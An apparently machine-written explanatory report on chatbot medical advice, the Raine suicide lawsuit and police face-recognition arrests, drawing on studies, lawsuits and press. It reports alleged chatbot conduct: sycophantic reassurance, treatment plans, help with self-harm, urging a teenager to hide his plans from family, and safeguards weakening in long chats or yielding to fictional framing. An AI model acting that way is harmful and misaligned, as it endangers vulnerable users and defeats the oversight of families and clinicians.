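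The second loss came when participants chose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so they chose little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant, when asked to explain a choice, wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

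In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), Ethan Goh, who leads a medical AI research network at Stanford University, pointed out that people may talk differently about their own health than about a made-up case. It's hard to say which way this biases the result. A person with real gallstones knows where it hurts without reading it in a case description, but may also be frightened or want to hear that it is nothing.

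### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Bean and colleagues collected their data in the autumn of 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models and human participants. The closest study is Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which offered an experimental chatbot to users of the Fitbit app, 13,917 of whom described symptoms they really had. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions of the chatbot, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model.

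One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final answer. Two of these used the standard questions that doctors learn to ask, such as when the problem began and what makes it worse, and two chose their own questions. Each version produced a list of possible diagnoses, which counted as accurate if the right one was among the first five. The four interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Those with standard questions scored 77.51% and those that chose their own scored 72.07%, a difference that could be due to chance.

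*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final one in 66 of 80 cases. A chatbot that waits for the user to volunteer the important symptom loses most of the advantage of questioning the patient.

Google's chatbot also produced more accurate lists than doctors who wrote their own from the same conversations. Unlike in an ordinary consultation, those doctors could not examine the patient or ask further questions. The researchers judged accuracy against diagnoses that participants said a healthcare provider had given them, and only 1,228 participants reported one. More importantly, the researchers measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list, not what participants concluded from it or did next. The study therefore suggests that interviewing can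 reduce the first loss in Bean's experiment, but it did not measure the second.

Other tests from 2026 use newer models but no human users. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* covers models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but its patients were scripted or simulated. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the largest share of acceptable answers, but all three models sometimes recommended less urgent care than the case required.

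Good scores on such tests would not prove that the gap has closed. When Bean and colleagues reran their experiment with copies of GPT-4o playing the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people had. They also succeeded on different scenarios, so their results did not predict which scenarios people would struggle with.

### The man who replaced his salt

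*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes one of the few published medical cases. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he had bought online, and used it for three months. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and began to hallucinate. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with a normal maximum of about 7. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

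The man's doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not establish what he had asked, which version of ChatGPT he had used, or whether the answer had included a warning. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, the answer named bromide as a possible substitute for chloride. It included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible but does not confirm it. The doctors thought that whatever he had read was probably about another purpose, such as cleaning, where the substitution makes sense. If so, he may have received a correct answer to a question that did not mention eating.

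### The lawsuits of 2026

Plaintiffs in several lawsuits have all or part of their conversations with chatbots, but the accounts below are their allegations. Scott Winters, a pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), written by his lawyers, he spent two years seeing doctors who largely dismissed his symptoms before he was diagnosed with a bowel disorder and chronic prostatitis. He began using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, in June 2024.

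At first he asked general questions. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, the answer explained when to seek medical attention and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. In February 2025 he asked whether certain results of a prostate test were typical of his condition. The chatbot asked whether the results were his own and offered to help with a treatment plan. He alleges that the disclaimers grew rarer as the conversations went on. (Current models vary widely here: on mental health questions, *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol never said it was not a doctor, while Grok 4.3 did so in 47.4% of answers.)

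Over the following months, Winters says, he uploaded X-rays and laboratory results, and the chatbot diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It allegedly advised him to stay in his recliner and not to treat his dizzy spells as serious until he had had at least eight to ten more. His family urged him to see a doctor. On 13 July 2025 he asked the chatbot about tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was "not something dangerous". Hours later he was in intensive care with blood clots in both lungs. He says his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots.

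CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reported that OpenAI maintains its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. But if the quotations are accurate, the chatbot offered a treatment plan, encouraging a use that OpenAI's terms discouraged. Causation may be harder for Winters to prove. He was already ill and dizzy, and might have spent much of that summer in a chair anyway. He also chose to follow the chatbot's advice over his family's, though he blames that choice on an attachment that the product encouraged.

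Three other suits concern drugs:

- **Samuel Nelson**, a college student, died of an overdose. His family alleges that on that day ChatGPT recommended combining Xanax, a sedative, with the herbal drug kratom, and suggested that he could add an antihistamine, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).
- **David Rosenthal**, from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He ended up in hospital with mental health problems, as CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reported.
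- **The parents of a woman with epilepsy** allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

Telling someone how to come off a prescribed drug is much further from general information than explaining what a test measures. If the parents' account is right, the exchange is hard to describe as anything but treatment. A court would still have to decide whether the chatbot's answer, the user's decision to act on it, or both caused the death.

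Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

### ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, six months after Winters's emergency, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and data from Apple Health. OpenAI now offers users a way to go over their own test results with a chatbot, as Winters says he did. The company says the product is meant "to support, not replace, medical care". But users who have shared a full medical record have more reason to think that the answer takes everything into account, so they may find it harder than before to keep in mind that the product is not meant to replace a doctor.

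OpenAI also changed the underlying models. According to *AI in Health Care* (2026), the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary of the Winters case, the company announced GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 and reported 71% fewer factual problems in answers about health, drawing on more than 260 physicians who had reviewed over 700,000 responses. More accurate answers would help in a case like the bromide poisoning only if the model also identified the purpose of the question.

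Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, published an independent test of ChatGPT Health in Nature Medicine in February 2026. They gave it written cases and compared its advice on urgency with the correct level of care. According to ArentFox Schiff, it recommended less urgent care than was needed in 51.6% of the emergencies. When a case included false reassurance, the odds that its recommendation would shift were 11.7 times higher. This is worrying because people who hope to avoid the hospital are likely to mention whatever has reassured them. ChatGPT Health also failed to show messages about crisis help in 10 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

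Part of the problem may have been the test itself. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) presents a partial replication in which five leading models answered both exam-style prompts that made them choose a letter from A to D and messages like those a patient might write, with no instructions on how to answer. Accuracy across the five models rose from 63.6% with the exam format to 70.1% with the patient-style messages.

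So the format accounts for some of the failures, but the models still got about three in ten cases wrong without it. The replication used a different set of cases, so its figures can't be used to correct the 51.6%. Its natural messages also came from researchers who knew which symptoms mattered. People in Bean's experiment often left those symptoms out, so a test that includes them probably overstates the models' accuracy, whatever the format.

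### People who have no doctor to ask

FindLaw attributes the growth in medical questions to the rising cost of American healthcare, which has left many of the people asking unable to afford a doctor. Their alternative is a search engine or no advice at all. Bean's results look less serious compared with those alternatives, since chatbot users chose the right course of action about as often as everyone else. Newer designs may do better. Breda and colleagues report that older online symptom checkers, where people enter symptoms and get back a list, were accurate only 20–40% of the time. Their own chatbot was accurate over 70% of the time when it interviewed people, although the studies did not all measure accuracy the same way.

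A chatbot can also help people whom doctors have failed. Bean and colleagues cite a press report about a mother who used ChatGPT to find the cause of her child's chronic pain after 17 doctors could not explain it. Winters turned to ChatGPT for the same reason. Such cases are reported because they ended unusually well or badly, so they show what can happen but not how often. They also involve different tasks. If a family takes a chatbot's suggestion to another doctor, the doctor can check it, but there may be no one to check the answer when a man asks a chatbot whether he can stay at home.

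Making chatbots more cautious does not solve the problem of bad advice. *CARE-Bench* points out that bad advice can delay care that someone needs or send them for care they don't need. A chatbot that recommends the emergency department for every headache would rarely miss a brain bleed, but it would be little help to an uninsured person trying to decide whether the visit is worth the bill.

Winters has asked the court to go further by ordering fixed refusals whenever someone seeks a diagnosis or treatment, an automatic end to conversations in a medical emergency, and a pause of ChatGPT Health until independent auditors have examined it. By his account, a refusal in February 2025 would have protected him. But refusals would also send people without a doctor back to a search engine, and most participants in Bean's study chose the wrong course of action with or without a chatbot. Requiring the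 chatbot to ask questions before it answers would preserve more of the benefit, and Google's results suggest that this works. It might have done little for Winters, who says he had already supplied his records and described his symptoms for months, and who needed to be told to go to hospital.

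## ChatGPT used by people in suicidal crisis

OpenAI's terms forbid anyone to use ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm", a blunter rule than its rules on medical questions. But OpenAI also built the chatbot to keep talking to people who mention suicidal thoughts, comfort them and point them to help, so the company prepared for people to confide in it. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over the death of a 16-year-old Californian, tests whether the company can call that misuse.

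### From schoolwork to confidant

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, his parents' lawyers. It consists of allegations, though it quotes his chats at length. OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had used "selective portions" of those chats.

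At first he asked about geometry, chemistry, Spanish verbs, the rules for teenage drivers, and which degree would get him into medical school. Late that autumn he wrote that his dog and his grandmother had died and that he felt nothing. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. His parents allege that it did not suggest that he see a mental health professional. He then told ChatGPT that he found the thought of suicide calming when he was anxious.

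By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. His family alleges that it had been giving him information about methods since January and continued after he uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts. When he wrote that he wanted someone at home to find out and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the matter between them. It allegedly offered to draft a farewell note and gave him practical help on the last night. He died on 11 April 2025.

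Adam typed his homework questions and his confessions into the same box and got replies in the same friendly tone, so the change in use was harder to see than it is for a Tesla driver who leaves the highway. If the complaint is accurate, he moved from an intended use to a forbidden one in small steps, and ChatGPT's replies encouraged several of them.

### The complaint's case against the design

The family argues that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to make people attached to it. It remembered personal details by default, it wrote as if it felt empathy, and it was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. As evidence, the family's lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI was describing an update it released two weeks after Adam's death, so the admission is weaker evidence about the version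 he used.

The other part of the design case concerns the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave) and the guidelines that came before it.

| Date | What OpenAI's rules required |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" |
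| February 2025 | Take "extra care", try to prevent imminent harm, never encourage or enable self-harm, and still never change or quit the conversation |

The family says that OpenAI replaced a clear refusal with contradictory instructions because it wanted people to keep chatting. The 2022 rule was narrower than the family suggests. It covered content that promotes or depicts self-harm, and a boy writing that life feels meaningless is not obviously asking for such content. A flat refusal could also leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. However, OpenAI had options besides refusing or continuing the conversation as usual. In September 2025, a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts by telling the user that it is not human and directing them to someone they trust or to 988, the US crisis line.

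OpenAI's later rules also banned enabling self-harm. If the quoted replies are genuine, the model broke those rules on the last night, whether or not Adam was violating the terms of use. The case would then involve the model's failure to follow good rules as well as the bad rules themselves.

A further claim is that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text and certain images of public figures, which suggests that OpenAI knew how to make it refuse firmly. The lawyers also cite press reports that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. OpenAI answered that the model had passed thorough mental health testing before release.

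### Why the safeguards weakened in long conversations

Both sides may be right about the testing. OpenAI appears to have tested GPT-4o on self-harm by asking one harmful question at a time, and the model scored 100%. When the company later tested it with conversations of several turns, the score fell to 73.5%, according to figures the complaint takes from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5. The tests may also have differed in difficulty, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop.

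On 26 August 2025, the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. It gave the example of a model that mentions a suicide hotline when someone first expresses suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

OpenAI did not explain the cause in detail, but the way these models work suggests a possible one. A language model writes each reply by continuing all the text it has been given. Early in a chat, that text is short and resembles the examples developers usually use to train a model to be careful. Hundreds of messages later, it includes a long record of intimate and agreeable replies, so the most likely continuation is another one. Memory also carries some of that record into the next chat.

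OpenAI also ran separate moderation software that scored messages for signs of self-harm. It flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 23 with more than 90% confidence. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April, but nothing stopped the conversations. The software scored the last photograph he uploaded at 0% for self-harm. Software that scores one message at a time can miss an ambiguous picture, but the weekly totals would have alarmed a reviewer.

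The family calls OpenAI's explanation a distraction from the change in the rules. They say ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in the first exchange of a chat. If so, shorter conversations would not have been enough to protect him.

### OpenAI's answer

In a court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI argued that any harm came at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted in NBC News' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* (2025). The company pointed to its rules, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibit anyone from using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also cited a clause under which people use the service at their "sole risk", and an FAQ page that, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety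 features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, warns users to check the chatbot's output independently.

The rest of the answer concerned causation. It said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he had also written about asking people he trusted for help and being ignored. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times".

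Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing". He said that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" and had no explanation for the chatbot's replies in the last hours of his life.

A hundred referrals is a lot, and it is evidence that ChatGPT did not only encourage Adam. But in his last weeks he sent more than 300 messages on a single day. OpenAI's own software flagged 377 messages, which makes roughly one referral for every four flagged messages, though the two figures come from opposing sides and may not count comparable things. The number of good replies also doesn't settle whether the bad ones did harm. The lawyers use a similar total against OpenAI, that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times to Adam's 213. That total has a similar flaw, since some of ChatGPT's mentions were presumably part of the referrals.

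His parents partly support the charge that he bypassed the safeguards. They say he got past warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was "building a character". But the excuse was easy to see through, which weakens the charge. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory had by then recorded that he was 16 and that he had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline".

### Whether the use was unforeseeable

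OpenAI can cite its own documents to argue that Adam's use was unauthorised and unintended. But those documents are also evidence that his use was foreseeable, because companies write rules against things they expect people to do.

Lawyers plead alternatives to keep all of them available, and by writing "and/or" OpenAI avoids committing to any one. But it had a reason to include "unforeseeable": in California, misuse defeats a product liability claim outright only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages, much as the Florida jury's division of fault did for Tesla.

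OpenAI had foreseen suicidal users in some detail. It had written instructions for talking to them, trained the model to give out crisis lines, built software to detect them and tested the model on requests for self-harm instructions. It could not easily make even the narrower claim that it did not foresee a user who would keep inventing reasons for his questions, because its terms forbid bypassing the safeguards and presenting a request as fiction is among the best-known ways of doing so.

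OpenAI's remaining argument is that Adam was responsible because he was told many times what to do and did not do it. Tesla made a similar argument about George McGee, but McGee was an adult who looked away from the road to find his phone. The safeguards are meant for people like a teenager in a suicidal crisis, and the crisis makes him less able to act on a warning. A safeguard that depends on his cooperation is therefore poorly designed for him.

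OpenAI's argument on causation is better, because Adam was at risk before he opened an account and nobody can say with confidence that he would have lived without ChatGPT. But his parents do not have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause. They claim that its design was a "substantial factor" in his death, which could be true even if he was already unwell. If the chatbot talked him out of letting his family see what he was planning, a jury could find that it removed a real chance of rescue.

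### The Section 230 argument

OpenAI also says that federal law bars the claims. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects a website from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a stranger on a forum encourages a reader to hurt himself, the reader's family usually cannot sue the forum for what the stranger wrote.

OpenAI would have difficulty meeting the condition that someone else provided the information, because ChatGPT composed the replies to Adam's messages. The company could argue that a model only rearranges what it learned from other people's writing, but that seems strained when the complaint is about a sentence addressed to Adam about his own family. Several of the claims also concern ChatGPT's design, such as its memory and the missing cut-off, rather than any particular statement.

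In November 2025, NBC News described Section 230's application to AI as uncertain. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* reported in June 2026 that courts had rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots.

### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published a month before the company's answer in court, gave its first estimates of how often such conversations happen. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that this was 1.2 million people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI put weekly users above 900 million in February 2026, so the same share would now be at least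 1.35 million.

The estimate is rough. OpenAI warns that any method sensitive enough to find rare conversations will also wrongly flag others. For example, if 1,000 in every million users really showed these signs, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 people correctly and 999 wrongly. The 0.15% also covers only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who give only indirect ones.

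Even an exact count of users in suicidal crisis would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many people have suicidal thoughts, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will have a large number of them. Some will have come to ChatGPT because they were already in trouble and it was free and available at any hour. To detect an effect, researchers would need to know how the same people, or similar ones, would have fared without it.

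In a September 2025 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died by suicide. He took the number of suicides worldwide and assumed that ChatGPT users accounted for about a tenth of them, in line with their share of the population. Because this method assumes that using ChatGPT doesn't affect the risk of suicide, the estimate cannot be evidence that ChatGPT raises or lowers that risk.

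A safeguard that failed with one in a thousand of these 1.2 million people would still fail with 1,200 of them every week.

### The trial on loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that comes closer to showing cause and effect. They had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which resembles addiction.

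People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they had. This is the result most often quoted, but the researchers set only a daily minimum. Participants chose how much longer to use the chatbot, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

The randomised comparisons found less dramatic effects. The voice versions seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but, if anything, less dependent. The lower dependence doesn't fit well with the idea that confiding in a chatbot creates the attachment. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence.

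Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so it could compare kinds of use but not use with non-use. It also studied adults for one month, whereas Adam was a teenager who used ChatGPT for seven months. The trial therefore neither supports nor undermines the Raines' account of him directly. It does give providers reason to treat very heavy use as a warning sign, regardless of the direction of causation. OpenAI now tracks emotional attachment to ChatGPT and estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened levels of it. Some of these users also appear in its other distress figures.

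### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced its first changes within weeks of the lawsuit. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI was starting to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. The company said these models apply safety rules more consistently. It also added reminders to take a break during long sessions and made crisis lines easier to reach.

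By October 2025 OpenAI had retrained its main model with help from more than 170 clinicians. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version. Clinicians who compared replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimates that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them, which addresses the weakness it had admitted in August.

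These are large improvements, and testing long conversations is the right approach. But OpenAI wrote the standard, picked the cases and reported the scores. The clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable, so part of any score depends on who is judging. More importantly, the figures measure only what the model wrote, not whether users called a helpline, told a parent or were alive a month later.

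The protections for teenagers have less evidence behind them. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to their child's, limit how the child uses ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detects possible distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported "encouraging engagement from families" but gave no numbers. The Raines object that parents have to find the controls and switch them on, and cite a *Washington Post* reporter who bypassed them in minutes. An alert might still have mattered to the Raines, who say they had no idea what their son was telling the chatbot, but they would have received one only if they had set up the controls for what looked like a homework tool.

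Age prediction is meant to protect teenagers whose parents have not set up parental controls. Software estimates whether someone is under 18 from how they use their account, and applies stricter rules if so. It will mistake some adults for children and miss some children. ChatGPT's memory allegedly already held Adam's age, so a prediction would have helped him only by triggering stricter rules, which did not yet exist.

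OpenAI has also felt pressure to loosen ChatGPT's restrictions. In October 2025 Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, that this had made it less enjoyable for many users without mental health problems, and that the company could now relax most of the restrictions. But the same week, California's governor signed a law that requires chatbot operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

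### The lawsuits that followed

On 6 November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits in California over GPT-4o, some for wrongful death. A California court has since coordinated a number of the cases about ChatGPT and mental health in one proceeding. By June 2026, more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI. That month, a Canadian mother also sued, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, 2026).

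State governments also took action that month. Besides its claims about medical advice, Florida's suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and it seeks to hold Altman personally liable. A coalition of state attorneys general began requesting information from OpenAI, which told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

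On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits as coordinated, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. It also counts four more cases filed by private plaintiffs in San Francisco that day. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

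The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They point to safeguards that are easy to get around and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent.

A misuse defence helps less against claims like these. In *Raine*, the family has to connect the product to Adam's death, so OpenAI can argue that he broke its rules. A state's claim over misleading statements depends on what the company told people before they signed up, and a user's later conduct doesn't affect whether an age rating was accurate. The rule that children need a parent's consent may even strengthen the states' case, since parents relied on OpenAI's description of the product when they consented.

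## Face recognition matches treated as grounds for arrest

When a police face search causes harm, it falls on someone other than the officer using the system, a person the software picked from a database for resembling a suspect. Scott Winters and Adam Raine, by contrast, used the chatbot that allegedly harmed them. The instructions are also clearer than for medical questions. In the United States, vendors and police policies commonly treat a match as an *investigative lead*, meaning a reason to look into a person, and require other evidence before an arrest.

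### How a police search works

An officer starts with a *probe image*, often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a *faceprint*, a numerical code for its structure, and compares it with the faceprints in a database of mug shots or driving licence photographs. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system typically lists the highest-scoring candidates first. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a University of Michigan law clinic describe these steps in the amended complaint in *Williams v. City of Detroit* (2023), which they wrote for a man wrongly arrested in Detroit.

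A high score means that the software rates two pictures as similar. It is not the probability that they show the same person, which also depends on how many people's pictures the software searched and whether the culprit's was among them. Scores become less reliable when the submitted image is dark or blurred, or when the face is turned away or partly covered.

Vendors acknowledge these limits. DataWorks Plus, which sold Detroit its system, told the city that some images might be "unsearchable" without correction for angle and lighting. Clearview AI includes a disclaimer with its search results saying they are not a reliable identification, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns about use facial recognition technology*. The company has told potential investors that 3,100 US police departments use its tools, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested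 by AI* (2025).

Simple arithmetic shows why a match needs checking. Suppose a database holds photographs of 10 million people, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. One search makes 10 million comparisons, so on average it returns this many wrong candidates:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If the culprit is in the database and the software finds him, it returns about 11 candidates, only one of whom is the culprit. If he is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, and the officer may be unable to tell this from the list. An error rate that sounds negligible for one comparison makes errors almost certain in a large search. If the comparisons are independent, only about one search in 22,000 would return no wrong candidates.

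The operator can require a higher score, which removes wrong candidates but also misses some culprits. Searching a smaller database also produces fewer wrong candidates, but the database is less likely to contain the culprit. The St. Louis area's system, for example, holds more than 250,000 mug shots and would return one wrong candidate in every four searches at the same error rate. A system that lists the nearest faces, however weak the resemblance, will return candidates every time.

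### The arrest of Robert Williams

On 2 October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. He was inside for two minutes, mostly with his back to the cameras, though a salesperson spoke to him face to face for about 25 seconds. The account below comes mainly from Williams's complaint. Detroit later settled the case without admitting liability.

The police did nothing for five months. In March 2019 a detective sent a dim, blurred still from the video to the department's intelligence unit, which forwarded it to the Michigan State Police. The state's software returned hundreds of possible matches, and a trained examiner chose the photograph from an expired driving licence belonging to Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a Detroit suburb. The state also had his newer licence photograph, which the software had not returned as a likely match.

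The state police sent Detroit's police an "Investigative Lead Report" with the words "investigative lead only" in red. A notice in capital letters warned that the document was not a positive identification and was "not probable cause to arrest", and that the police needed to investigate further. *Probable cause*, the legal standard for an arrest, is enough evidence for a reasonable belief that the person committed a crime. The report left out the similarity score and the other candidates, and Detroit's police did not ask for them.

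Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May. He tried to show photographs to the store's employees, but a Shinola representative told him the company did not want to force them to appear in court. On 30 July he instead arranged a line-up of six photographs for a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. A detective had told her that face recognition had produced a match. Bussa, who knew which man was the suspect, stood close by as she compared the six faces with a still she had brought and picked Williams.

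Bussa requested an arrest warrant the same day. He wrote that face recognition "came back with a hit" and that the contractor had identified Williams, but did not mention that she was not an eyewitness. A sergeant who did mainly administrative work and had no investigative experience approved the request. A prosecutor and then a magistrate accepted it, though Bussa had not sent either of them the video.

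On 9 January 2020 officers arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters. He spent about 30 hours in custody. When investigators showed him the still, he held it up beside his face, and they realised they had the wrong man. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later. Nobody had checked where he was at the time of the theft, when he was driving home from work outside Detroit.

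James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, called this "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". But the notice was also unclear, because it required Bussa to investigate further without specifying what would count. A line-up is an ordinary part of an investigation, so he could have arranged one and believed he had complied. According to the complaint, he had received no training as a detective, and the department's new rules on face recognition applied only to its intelligence unit.

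### Why the line-up added so little

A line-up is most useful when the police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to looks, such as a fingerprint or a phone record. If a witness then picks that person, the police have two independent pieces of evidence against him, and it would take a coincidence for both to be misleading. When the police find a suspect through face recognition, they already know that he looks like the culprit, so the witness's choice adds little evidence.

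Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies mistaken identifications, told the Post that software may find someone many people could not tell apart from the culprit. "Of course they're going to pick him," he said. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls the result "a rigged lineup".

Invented numbers illustrate the difference. In the search described earlier, with one culprit among 11 candidates, each candidate starts with a 9% chance of being guilty. Suppose a witness would pick the culprit from a line-up 80% of the time but would pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time. Being picked then raises a candidate's chance of guilt from 9% to only 12%. If an innocent suspect did not especially resemble the culprit, the witness might pick him one time in six, as by guessing among six photographs. Being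 picked would then raise the chance of guilt to 32%.

The line-up in the Williams case was even weaker. The contractor had no memory of the thief, so she compared a photograph of Williams with the video, as the software and the state's examiner had already done.

Michael Feldman, a security guard in St. Louis, suffered a brain injury in an assault and told the police investigating it that he remembered very little. They showed him a line-up that included Christopher Gatlin, a face recognition match. Feldman first pointed to another man, then wavered. A detective encouraged him to imagine the two men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. Prosecutors dropped the case after a judge watched a recording of the line-up and excluded the identification.

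Some officers skip the line-up and compare the two pictures themselves. This has the same flaw, and people are poor at telling unfamiliar lookalikes apart. Relying too much on the software can make their judgment worse. The Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match for prints at the top of a computer's list.

### What the Washington Post found

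Reporters at the Post identified 75 police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of those departments shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records from 17 had too little detail to establish whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

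Those 15 departments are nearly two thirds of the 23 with usable records, but the proportion may not hold for the whole country. The 40 departments chose to share their files, and those that keep poor records or refuse to release them may behave worse. The finding also counts departments rather than arrests, so a department that broke the rule once counts the same as one that broke it every week. The 15 departments were in 12 states, so the practice was not confined to one place.

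Police can still arrest the right person without corroborating a match. The Post found four such arrests in Florence, Kentucky. One ended in a guilty plea, and the other three cases were pending. The local prosecutor said officers should be free to use "common sense and available methods". But officers using common sense are often just judging that two faces look the same, and the software has already selected faces for their similarity.

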